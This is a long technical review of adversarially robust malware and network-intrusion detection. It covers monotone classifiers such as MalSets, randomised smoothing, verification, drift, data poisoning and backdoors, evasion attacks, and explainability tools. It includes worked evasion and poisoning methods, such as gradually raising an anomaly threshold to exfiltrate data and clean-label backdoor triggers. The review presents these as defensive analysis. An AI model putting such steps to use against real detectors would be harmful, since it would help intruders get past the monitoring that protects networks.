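The ERDALT system tries to learn a transformation from 1,033 examples of attacks. Its first layer combines features so that the known changes never lower its outputs, and the rest of the network is monotone. ERDALT caught 96.0% of attacked files with an AUC of 93.0%, compared with 82.0% and 91.6% for an ordinary network. The proof covers ERDALT only if the training examples include every effect an attack can have on the features. Adversarial training of ordinary decision trees gave about the same measured robustness and an AUC of 97.6%, so ERDALT showed no practical advantage in these tests.

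### The early cost of 13 points

Using monotonicity against malware authors is an older idea. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained a monotone version of XGBoost on Windows programs from a collection of 1.1 million. They examined 13 categories of features to determine which ones an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept imported functions, because malware usually needs the functions it imports, and dropped network addresses, because an attacker can easily move to another server.

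A monotone detector can still use evidence that a program is harmless, such as a digital signature. Incer and colleagues set a feature to 1 when a trusted company had *not* signed the program. An attacker can remove a signature, which sets the feature to 1, but can rarely obtain one. The detector can therefore treat signed programs more leniently without giving attackers an easy way to lower their scores.

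That depends on attackers being unable to get signatures. Microsoft has since described malware authors who impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues limited their list to well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. This rule would exclude a newly registered impostor, but not an attacker who signed malware with a listed company's stolen key.

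Averaged over five test dates, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware and the monotone one 61.9%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Incer and colleagues called the 13-point loss "the cost of security". Some of the loss must come from missing information rather than monotonicity, because the monotone detector used about 100,000 features and the ordinary one about 200,000.

They also combined the two detectors and raised an alarm if either did. The table shows results for the test date in November 2013. The last column gives the detection rate guaranteed no matter how many of the permitted changes an attacker makes.

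| Detector | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Guaranteed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 73.7% | none |
| Monotone | 1.10% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Either one | 1.10% | 72.9% | 55.9% |

Combining the two detectors recovered nearly all the ordinary detection. Each detector needed a stricter threshold to limit total false alarms, which lowered the guaranteed rate by about 6 points. The combination suits most buyers better than either detector alone.

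Microsoft also added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018 and ran them beside the existing models. According to Microsoft, they catch less malware overall, but one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models miss. Microsoft gives no false-positive rate with this figure. It also feeds the models' outputs into another model that makes the final decision, so the guarantee applies to that decision only if this last model is monotone too.

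The same principle works for programs run in a sandbox. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in the log of a program's behaviour can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but cannot lower it. An alarm triggered partway through a run therefore still stands at the end, whatever harmless activity the program adds.

### MalSets

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android detector designed to reduce the drawbacks of monotonicity. MalSets represents an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions the app requests, the functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. Most detectors of this type use only about 10,000 strings selected from the training data. In the paper's dataset, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year.

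MalSets scores an app in three steps:

1. A general-purpose text model converts every string, including new ones, into numbers, and a small neural network reduces these to 200 values, none of them negative.
2. For each of the 200 positions, *max pooling* keeps only the largest value that any string in the app has there.
3. The *monotone head* adds up the 200 results, using weights that are never negative.

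Written as a formula, with φ_*j*(*s*) for the value of string *s* at position *j*, the score is

*f*(*S*) = *b* + Σ_*j* *w_j* × max over *s* in *S* of φ_*j*(*s*), with every *w_j* ≥ 0.

An added string cannot lower any of the maximums, and no weight is negative, so the score cannot fall. Max pooling alone would not guarantee this, because with a negative weight, raising a maximum lowers the score. For example, if an app's maximums at two positions are 3 and 0, and benign code raises the second to 4, weights of 1 and −1 would drop the score from 3 to −1, whereas weights of 1 and 0.1 would raise it from 3 to 3.4.

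Herzog and colleagues used the same 224,965 apps as McFadden and colleagues. They trained MalSets and twelve published detectors on apps from 2021, tuned them on the first half of 2022 and tested them on the following 30 months. Each month, every detector received correct labels for 400 new apps, mostly those with the least certain predictions, to imitate the work of a team of analysts. They then compared the detectors under five attacks, each of which could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. The weakest attack chose pieces at random. The strongest, APG, had access to the model and always added the piece that lowered the score most. The attacks changed each app's features using the recorded effects of each piece, without rebuilding the app.

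The table gives F1 without an attack, then the attack success rate and F1 under APG. In the last two columns, the altered malware also entered the pool of apps for monthly retraining. In the "evade" column, the attacker stopped once the detector classified the malware as benign. In the "evade and hide" column, the attacker continued until the detector was so confident that it would probably not select the app for analysts to label.

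| Detector | F1, no attack | Attack success rate | F1, attack | F1, evade | F1, evade and hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| MalSets with unrestricted weights | 48.1 | 96.5% | 2.3 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 0.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| TIF | 39.6 | 100% | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
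| RAMDA | 36.3 | 64.4% | 15.2 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| DREBIN | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Monotone trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets. The proof already guaranteed this, so the result mainly confirms that the program implements the formula correctly. MalSets has the same guarantee as the monotone trees, an adaptation of Incer and colleagues' detector, but scored 14.5 points higher. Much of the earlier loss in performance therefore came from the choice of model.

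### Has MalSets removed the cost?

Herzog and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance for MalSets, but without an attack, two of the twelve published detectors had a higher F1 and the random forest matched it. The fairest comparison is with the same design with unrestricted weights, which scored 48.1. Making the head monotone therefore lowered F1 by 9.7 points, or about 20%. All these scores are low. If MalSets had equal precision and detection rate, each would be about 38%.

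They also say that MalSets loses proportionally less performance from being monotone than any other monotone detector. Their own experiments contradict this, because a version limited to 10,000 strings lost only 18% when they made its head monotone. Reading every string improved F1 both with and without the constraint, but did not reduce the relative loss from the constraint.

The open vocabulary should help because the more strings a detector reads, the less likely a benign app is to contain all the strings it reads in a piece of malware. Herzog and colleagues report that this happens for 32% of malware when the detector reads 10,000 strings, 14% when it reads 100,000 and 3% when it reads all of them. Yet a monotone max-pooling detector with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no text model had an F1 of 40.5, slightly better than MalSets. Max pooling and a longer list may therefore explain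 most of the improvement over older monotone detectors. MalSets did give more useful confidence estimates, which help analysts decide which apps to check.

Retraining also narrows MalSets' advantage over the unrestricted version. Once analysts' labels for altered malware fed into the monthly updates, APG's success rate against the unrestricted version fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. That version's F1 was then 1.7 points below MalSets', which could be due to variation between training runs. When the attacker also avoided labelling, the gap grew to 8.1 points. A buyer has to weigh these gains against the 9.7 points MalSets loses when nobody attacks. MalSets makes most sense where attackers are common or labels arrive slowly.

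MalSets scored exactly the same in every column, probably because APG found no code that lowered its score and so left the malware unchanged. The retraining experiment therefore didn't test an attacker who adds code to corrupt the training data. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning.

The most serious limit is that the proof requires every string in the original app to remain visible. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove or obfuscate features, but test neither. Montaruli and colleagues' results on PyPI packages show that obfuscation can be a practical attack. It might work particularly well against max pooling. In the opening example, an attacker who hides the single feature worth +3 leaves the detector with no evidence. MalSets should be less fragile because it combines 200 maximums, but each maximum still depends on a single string.

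### Certificates from random noise

Monotonicity suits network traffic less well, because an attacker can often move a feature in either direction, for example by sending longer or shorter messages to change the average packet size. *Randomised smoothing* offers a guarantee against small changes in any direction. The detector classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added to its features, and returns the majority verdict. A slight change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

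With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, suppose that a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, more than half, receives the verdict "malicious". The majority verdict then stays the same for every change smaller than

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared shifts. If σ is 0.25 and *p* is 90%, *R* is 0.32.

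Nobody can test every possible copy, so the program tests a sample and uses a cautious lower limit for *p*. If the detector labels all 200 copies in a sample "malicious", the 99.9% lower confidence limit for *p* is 96.6%, and *R* cannot exceed 0.46 with the same noise. A larger sample would allow a larger *R*, but the detector has to run once for every copy, which takes a lot of computation on a busy network.

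*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a smoothed detector's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the detector is guaranteed to classify correctly under any change up to a given size. The paper attributes the gap to the conservative estimate that a sample of 200 requires. But the measured figure also leaves out inputs that the detector misclassified before any attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. In addition, the attacks were designed on a different model, and stronger ones might have lowered the measured figure. If both figures covered the same inputs and changes, the true robustness would lie between them.

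Smoothing also needs noise that resembles what an attacker can do. An intruder can pad packets, delay them or insert dummy packets, and a small numerical shift in each feature poorly represents an inserted packet. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds all three changes into the noise and reports much stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six traffic-analysis models and two datasets. *BARS* instead adjusts the noise to the model's decision boundary, and reports tighter guarantees than its baselines on three traffic-analysis systems. Both papers compare the strength of guarantees, and a detector can have a stronger guarantee without catching more attacks.

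Gimenez and colleagues consider smoothing a poor fit for malware detection and report that it significantly lowers accuracy. They were proposing a rival method, but their main objection is sound. Malware authors need not keep their changes small, and a certificate for changes smaller than 0.32 offers no protection against a change of 5.

### Proving one property at a time

*Formal verification* proves that a trained model has a property for every input in a defined set. Suppose a detector's score is 2*a* − 0.4*b* − 0.3*c*, where each letter is 1 if a file has that feature and 0 if not, and the threshold is 1. A malicious file with only feature *a* scores 2. If the attacker can add *b* and *c* but cannot remove *a*, the lowest possible score is 1.3. The detector will therefore always flag the file, even though it is not monotone, since *b* and *c* lower its score.

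For a neural network, finding the exact lowest score an attacker can cause is usually too slow, so a verifier calculates a lower bound on it. If the bound is above the detection threshold, no attack using the permitted changes can succeed. If it isn't, a successful attack may exist, or the bound may just be too loose. Training can also aim to raise this bound for malicious files.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) applies this method to PDF files, which have a tree structure with several branches under a root. Under one robustness property, an attacker cannot make the detector classify a malicious PDF as benign by deleting content from any two branches. Monotonicity does not protect against deletion. Another property gives the same protection against unlimited insertions in all branches but one.

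A property that covers changes to more branches tends to cause more false alarms, because it includes more versions of each malicious file and some of these will look like ordinary documents. According to the paper, properties limited to a few branches keep the false-positive rate low while still making evasion harder. The paper contrasts this approach with monotonicity, to which it attributes Incer and colleagues' 13-point loss, although their detector also used fewer features.

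### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate can show that a detector will keep flagging certain inputs, but not that the detector catches enough malware or raises few false alarms. A buyer therefore also needs the detector's detection rate and false-positive rate on recent, unaltered inputs.

The guarantee also covers only specified changes: additions for MalSets, small shifts in the features for a smoothed detector, and edits to particular branches for a PDF classifier. It does not hold against an attacker who finds another way to keep the attack working.

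Most of these proofs start from the features the model receives and assume that the rest of the system works. If an attacker makes the extractor skip part of a file, a monotone detector may lose the evidence it needed to raise an alarm. Even a perfect certificate for a PDF scanner doesn't help if the file goes to a different scanner, as in Nasr and colleagues' attack on Gmail.

A monotone detector remains monotone after retraining as long as its weights stay within the same limits and its features still satisfy the original assumptions. But smoothing certificates and verified properties depend on the exact trained model, so a team has to recompute the certificates and recheck the properties each time it retrains.

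## Retraining and the risk of learning from the attacker

Teams retrain detectors, even when that means recomputing certificates, because of *drift*, which is change over time in benign or malicious inputs that makes a trained model outdated. *Adaptability* is how quickly a detector regains its accuracy after drift, and how many labels and how much computing time that takes.

Some drift comes from routine changes in software and networks. A new version of Android changes which functions ordinary apps call, and a company's traffic changes suddenly when it moves its files to a cloud service. Attackers cause other drift, some of it deliberately aimed at detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

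Changes caused by software updates and changes made by attackers can look identical in the data, but they respond differently to retraining. A new Android version doesn't change in response to the detector, so retraining on recent data usually solves the problem. An attacker can study the retrained detector and change the malware again, or try to supply some of the training data.

### How quickly a fixed detector goes out of date

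*Moirae* (2026) compares its Android detector, which is made of AI agents, with older detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One of the older detectors, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. If half the test apps were malicious, guessing would score 50%. The three-year scores of McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors show that detectors can decay even faster.

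Moirae's own accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% without any training on Android apps, although its detection rate fell to about 77% in 2021. This comparison may make Moirae look better than it is, because the AI models inside it were presumably trained after 2021, and their training data may have included information about malware in the test. That would be a form of the temporal snooping that Arp and colleagues describe.

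Benign software drifts too. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, lets researchers measure changes in both benign and malicious apps.

A team can retrain its model at fixed intervals. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) instead proposes retraining only when a separate program detects drift. Either way, the team needs correct labels for new files, but expert labelling is slow and expensive. Most teams therefore label a small selection and collect the rest of their data from public or automated sources.

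A detector becomes less accurate if it is never retrained, but retraining it on the traffic or files it receives means that anyone who sends them can influence it.

### A threshold that follows the attacker

Suppose a detector measures how much data a server uploads each hour. The running average is 100 MB, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 20 MB above the average. After each reading that causes no alarm, the average moves a tenth of the way towards that reading.

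An intruder who controls the server wants to upload 200 MB of stolen files an hour. Doing so immediately would trigger an alarm, so the intruder first uploads 120 MB, exactly at the threshold. The average rises to 102 MB and the threshold to 122 MB. An upload of 122 MB then raises the threshold to 124 MB. By continuing to upload at the threshold, the intruder raises it to 200 MB after 40 hours without triggering an alarm.

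The owner could limit each update to 0.5 MB, but this would also slow the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes. Suppose a new backup job raises uploads to 160 MB an hour. The detector flags each reading until the threshold reaches that level, and an administrator approves each flagged reading so that the detector can learn from it.

| | No cap | Cap of 0.5 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Hours before the intruder can upload 200 MB unnoticed | 40 | 160 |
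| False alarms caused by the backup job | 11 | 80 |

The cap makes the attack take four times as long but doesn't stop it, and the backup job now causes about seven times as many false alarms.

Legitimate data can stop the attack. If four servers share one average and the intruder controls only one of them, the other three keep pulling the average back towards 100 MB, and it settles at about 107 MB however long the intruder continues.

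In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved that an attacker without outside constraints can effectively poison a detector that flags anything too far from the centre of past data. The attacker's gain can have a strict upper bound if the attacker controls a limited share of the traffic, or if the false-positive rate has to stay below a limit. The false-positive limit helps because moving the centre towards the attack also moves it away from ordinary traffic, which then starts to cause alarms. These theoretical results are for one simple detector and do not carry over to neural networks.

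### Flipped labels and backdoors

The intruder in this example used *gradual poisoning*, which shifts a detector's baseline of normal behaviour in small steps. Attackers can also poison the labelled data used to train a classifier.

In *label flipping*, some training examples have the wrong label, such as attacks marked as benign. The attacker does not need access to the label database. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) altered harmless Android apps so that antivirus products labelled them malicious, and detectors trained on those labels learned the mistake. Poisoning 1% of the samples was enough to make several kinds of model unusable.

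The amount of poisoned training data needed to degrade a detector varies greatly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports no measurable attack success when 5% or 10% of the attack labels in the training data were flipped. At 15%, the detector missed 38.7% of attacks. The detector was a small experimental classifier trained on 1,600 samples, so the threshold between 10% and 15% is unlikely to apply to other detectors.

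A *backdoor* mainly affects inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, so ordinary tests may not reveal it. In experiments on small images, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that label flipping visibly reduced accuracy. The backdoors it tested succeeded at least 96.7% of the time and never lowered accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points.

Many backdoor attacks on malware detectors are *clean-label* attacks, in which every poisoned file has its correct label, so checking the labels cannot reveal the attack. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain the trigger, and the model learns to associate the trigger with harmless software.

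### A backdoor in network traffic

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to the dataset in Zaro's experiments. The trigger was a change to one or two features of a flow, such as its duration. When the trigger used two features, accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed at about 97%.

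They then tried to repair the network by *pruning* it (disabling the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger) and then training it further on clean data. The table shows the attack success rate for password-guessing traffic before and after this repair.

| Share of training data poisoned | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
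| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

In this table, poisoning 0.001% of the data, or ten flows in a million, gives a success rate of only 28%, although Spelter and colleagues emphasise that this share is enough for an effective backdoor. They report rates close to 100% at the lowest levels tested when they poisoned two packet-rate features together. Complete success in this table requires poisoning 0.005% of the data, which is still only 50 flows in a million, far too few for an analyst to find by checking a random sample.

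The experiment changed feature values directly, and some of the new values may be impossible to produce with real traffic. The attack success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the training table, and one who can only send traffic may succeed less often.

Repairing a poisoned model starts with identifying the trigger. Spelter and colleagues trained a reference model on a small set of trusted data, then looked for features to which the suspect model responded differently. They describe the separation between poisoned and unpoisoned features as unambiguous, but in one of their three cases an unpoisoned feature ranked slightly above the poisoned one. At one poisoning level, the attack also still succeeded 26% of the time after the repair. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether this was chance or a real weakness. Either way, a team should measure the attack success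 rate again after a repair.

### Poisoned malware updates

In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a clean-label backdoor against malware detectors that receive regular updates. The attacker could see the detector's scores and contribute harmless programs to the update, but could not choose their labels. The method made the backdoor substantially more successful than the trigger alone, without much loss of accuracy on clean files. The improvement was especially large when the attacker poisoned only a small share of the update data.

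A team can filter new training data for outliers, but this doesn't reliably remove poisoned files. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, found that one standard filter removed every poisoned file in some versions of an attack but none in another version, which succeeded 87% of the time. That version poisoned 1% of the training data, and the detector still classified 97.9% of clean files correctly. Utomo and colleagues altered only feature vectors, so some of these triggers might not work in real programs.

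How a team selects files for retraining can affect whether an attack succeeds. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied a team that uses a drift detector to find the 500 most unusual new files, which analysts then inspect. To succeed, malware has to both fool the classifier and stay out of those 500.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. Some drift detectors use an autoencoder, which has to represent each training file distinctly enough to rebuild it. As the number of poisoned files grew, the autoencoder had to spread them out, and files with the trigger ended up further from typical benign software, so analysts were more likely to inspect them. Similarly, larger changes to malware could fool the classifier more often but make the files look more unusual. A drift detector built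 on an ordinary classifier instead of an autoencoder was much easier to evade.

In their tests on the classifier alone, one change to the malware succeeded every time, both before poisoning and after 100 poisoned files entered a training set of about 35,000. The poisoning therefore did not raise the success rate. With a smaller change, 1,000 poisoned files raised it from 77.7% to 85.5%. A poisoning study should always report how often the trigger works on a clean model, so that readers can tell how much the poisoning contributed.

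A structural guarantee against evasion does not solve this problem, because proofs like the one for MalSets do not cover poisoned training data.

### Attacks on a detector that adapts every month

Even with clean training data, an adaptive detector may remain easy to evade. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that converts each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. The network is trained to represent old and new files similarly, so that what it learns from the old labelled files also applies to new ones.

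AdvDA was trained on malware from March to May 2024. Each monthly update combined this old data with 500 labelled files from the current month, and the updated model was tested on the next month's malware, from August to December. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month had not appeared in the month before.

The white-box attack, PGD, could alter every pixel of the image slightly. The black-box attack, MalGuise, modified the program file while preserving its behaviour, and had access only to the detector's score. Li and colleagues retrained AdvDA on examples of one attack or the other. The table shows five of the nine models they compared. Its figures are averages over five months and over three false-positive rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%). "Large" and "small" refer to the size of the pixel changes, and the PGD column is for large changes.

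| Defence | PGD success | MalGuise success | Detection rate, no attack | Training hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Trained on small PGD changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Trained on large PGD changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Trained on MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Trained on MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

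Neither kind of training gave reliable protection against the other attack. Training on small PGD changes reduced the success rate of equally small attacks to 3.2%, but large attacks still succeeded 75.9% of the time. As in McFadden and colleagues' experiments, the detectors became robust mainly to the changes they had trained on.

The drop in ordinary detection also depended on the attack. Protecting against large PGD changes lowered the detection rate by almost 13 percentage points. Training on MalGuise versions of new malware lowered it by 0.3 points, well within the variation between months. Adding MalGuise versions of the old malware reduced attack success by only another 2 points, but detection fell by more than half and each update took over 18 hours.

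The MalGuise figures matter more to a buyer because MalGuise produces real files. PGD can alter almost every pixel independently, so the resulting image is unlikely to correspond to a working program. A defence against MalGuise had almost no effect on ordinary detection. But the attack's 12.9% success rate against the undefended model may not hold for other detectors. On the same malware, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network, which was first trained on photographs, is less sensitive to small local changes.

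They measured attack success only on malware that all nine models detected before the attack. Otherwise, each model would be tested on different malware, and a better detector could look less robust than a weak one. The weak detector might catch only the most obvious malware, which is hard to disguise, while the better one would also catch borderline cases, which are easier to disguise.

The common set makes the comparison fairer, but it is small, with 54 to 541 files depending on the month and false-positive rate. It also leaves out most borderline malware, so multiplying the detection rate by the share of attacks that failed would probably overstate the robust detection rate.

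The experiment also could not test drift in harmless software, because the benign files had no dates. Li and colleagues assumed that the 500 monthly labels were correct, and they did not let the attacker poison an update.

### Whether retraining itself weakens evasion

Retraining changes a model's parameters, so an attack designed for an earlier version may fail against the new one. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested this with three network detectors: a simple neural network, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a linear support vector machine (SVM). They retrained each one daily on a random sample of all the traffic so far, without adding adversarial examples.

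The attacker calculated changes from the model's gradients on one day, then used them on that day's model and on the next two versions. The table shows the detection rate under PGD.

| Detector | No attack | Same day | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| CNN | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| SVM | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

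Detection recovered substantially after one update. The CNN's same-day accuracy was 58%, much lower than its detection rate, because the attack also altered benign flows and caused many false alarms.

elShehaby and Matrawy explain that retraining shifts the model's weights, so the old changes no longer push inputs in the right direction. This is plausible, but the SVM's complete recovery is surprising. Attacks often transfer between separately trained models, and here the old and new versions shared some of their training data. The experiment also covered only three days of one dataset and changed features directly, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

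The protection would probably disappear if the attacker also updated the attacks. In the same-day column, where the attacker has the model's current gradients, the neural network missed half the attacks and the SVM missed all of them. elShehaby and Matrawy did not calculate new attacks against the retrained models, but nothing in the retraining would make those models resist such attacks. Daily updates therefore help only if attackers need more than a day to obtain the model's details and act on them. That may often be true, since outsiders rarely have access to a network detector's internals.

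elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that retraining would probably not help against an attacker who makes blind changes, such as adding random padding to packets. These changes do not depend on the model's gradients, so they do not go out of date when the model is retrained, though they also work less consistently. Frequent updates could help an attacker who can contribute training data, because a poisoned example would reach the working detector within a day.

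## Transparency to analysts and to attackers

Daily retraining hampers only attackers who don't know the current model's details, so an owner who reveals those details may lose the protection. But the people who work with a detector need some information about how it classifies activity, and they don't all need the same information.

An analyst has a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real and wants to know what set it off. An auditor wants evidence that the detector works as its owner claims, such as test results and the date of the last retraining. A customer wants to know what the detector misses and how often it raises false alarms, while an attacker wants to know which changes would get an attack through. A list of the features behind an alarm helps both the analyst and the attacker, but a detection rate measured on recent malware helps the customer and is of little use to the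 attacker.

An owner can provide transparency in three ways:

- An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow. In a decision tree, the reader answers one question at a time, such as whether the average packet is shorter than 130 bytes, until the answers lead to a verdict.
- An *explanation added afterwards* comes from a second program that describes a model too complicated to read. A local explanation covers one verdict, and a global explanation covers the model as a whole.
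- *Disclosure* means releasing the code, the trained parameters, the training data or the test results.

Disclosure and understandability are separate properties of a detector. A neural network with a million published parameters is nearly impossible to follow, while a vendor can keep ten readable rules secret. Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, assume that vendors will not let customers see their models. In that case, customers need explanation tools that use only a detector's inputs and outputs.

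### Dividing a score among three features

The most common explanations use *additive feature attribution*, which splits a score into a base value and one contribution per feature:

score = base value + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + … + contribution *n*.

Suppose the login-guessing flow scores 0.93 on a detector with three features: packet rate, average packet size and duration. The base value is the detector's average score, here 0.08. Knowing only the packet rate raises the score to 0.48, and knowing only the packet size raises it to 0.18. Knowing both raises it to 0.98, because few harmless programs send packets this small this often. Knowing the duration lowers the score by 0.05 in every case.

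The packet rate alone adds 0.40 and the packet size alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.90, which is 0.40 more than the sum. SHAP, a widely used tool, divides this extra 0.40 between them by adding the features in every possible order and averaging the results. The packet rate adds 0.40 if it comes before the packet size and 0.80 if it comes after, so its contribution is 0.60. The packet size adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.30. The total is 0.08 + 0.60 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.93.

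These contributions do not predict how the detector's score would change if a feature changed. Subtracting the packet rate's contribution of 0.60 from the score gives 0.33, but the score without that feature would be 0.13.

To treat a feature as unknown, SHAP fills in values from other inputs. This can create impossible flows, since a flow's packet rate, duration and number of packets depend on one another. Subasi and colleagues warn that strongly correlated features can make such explanations misleading. Calculating exact contributions also requires a score for every combination of features. Three features have only eight combinations, but 82 have about 5 × 10²⁴, so in practice SHAP estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations. Kumar and Thing needed about 626 seconds to explain 1,000 verdicts. At that speed, explaining a day's 199 alarms would take about two minutes, but explaining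 all 1,000,000 of the day's events would take about a week.

LIME, another common tool, makes small changes to one input and fits a linear model to the detector's responses. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

### Whether readable models detect less

Choosing a transparent model would mean losing accuracy if only complicated models could detect attacks well. Subasi and colleagues tested this by training a decision tree, a linear model and a neural network on two public datasets, one with traffic from a 5G network and one with a denial-of-service attack. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), averaged over ten runs.

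| Dataset | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G traffic | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Denial of service | 0.997 | 0.944 | 0.985 |

The tree performed as well as the neural network on the first dataset and better on the second. Subasi and colleagues also cite high scores for tree-based models on eight other datasets, and conclude that deep neural networks are not needed for existing intrusion data.

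The linear model is also readable but did worse. On the denial-of-service data, the published scores imply false-positive rates of about 0.3% for the tree, 0.8% for the network and 8% for the linear model. How much accuracy a team loses by choosing a readable model therefore depends on which one it picks.

The neural network was also a weak baseline. Subasi and colleagues deliberately made it as simple as possible, with two hidden layers of ten nodes each. A larger network might have done better, although the tree's scores left little room for improvement. In *Enhancing Accountability, Resilience, and Privacy of Intelligent Networks with XAI* (2025), Senevirathna, Sandeepa and colleagues found that neural networks had the highest raw performance on a different task, classifying encrypted traffic, but still judged LightGBM the most practical choice. LightGBM combines many decision trees, so,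 like a neural network, it is hard for a person to read.

A more serious doubt is whether the datasets are too easy. On the 5G data, the tree relied most on two features, "Seq" and "sTtl". "sTtl" is the number of network hops that a packet from the sender may still make, which depends mainly on the sender's operating system and location. "Seq" appears to be a record's position in the recording. If so, it could reveal when the attacks took place, as the time of recording did in Roy and Minu's benchmark. Subasi and colleagues do not examine this possibility. If the tree did succeed through such shortcuts, its score is weak evidence that a readable model could catch attacks on a live network.

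### Shortcuts behind near-perfect scores

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee to look for shortcuts in models that people cannot read. Trustee works in four steps:

1. It trains a decision tree to imitate the model's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are correct.
2. It repeats this with different samples and keeps the tree with the highest *fidelity*, meaning the closest match to the model's verdicts.
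3. It cuts the tree back to the few branches that handle the most inputs.
4. It repeats the whole process and outputs the tree that agrees best with the others.

Without cutting, a tree can be too large for anyone to follow. One that imitated a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 had 899 nodes. Reduced to its three main branches, it showed that the forest recognised Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory, by the size of the server's largest reply. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between replies separated the attacks almost as well, because the attack program in the recording never closed its connections.

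They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same program but closed each connection after the leak. The forest identified none of them as Heartbleed. It classified traffic as benign or as one of 13 kinds of attack, so it may have labelled some of them as another kind, and a detector would still have raised an alarm for those. Even so, the forest had clearly learned how one recording was made rather than how Heartbleed works.

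Another model, nPrintML, reads packets bit by bit and reached an F1 score of 0.999 on the same dataset. Trustee's tree separated benign from malicious traffic by the remaining hop count, which differed because benign traffic came from inside the recorded network and attacks came from outside. With that field and other prominent ones removed, nPrintML still scored 0.990 using only the optional fields of the TCP header. On about 4,000 flows from a university campus, its average F1 was 0.28, and it identified none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The campus labels came from a conventional detector's alerts and may contain errors, but those alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

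Given these results, the decision trees probably did well in large part because the datasets are easy. Subasi and colleagues cite high scores for trees on datasets including CIC-IDS2017. A simple tree can match a complicated network when both can use the same shortcut. It is still unclear whether readable models would match more complicated ones on harder data.

Explanations can also guide the collection of better data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes using Trustee to find a shortcut in the number of remaining hops, collecting new data without it, and then finding another in a field that sets how much data a machine is ready to receive. After another round of collection, no obvious shortcut remained, but the researchers still could not guarantee that the models had no hidden ones. Finding no shortcuts with Trustee therefore does not prove that a model is sound.

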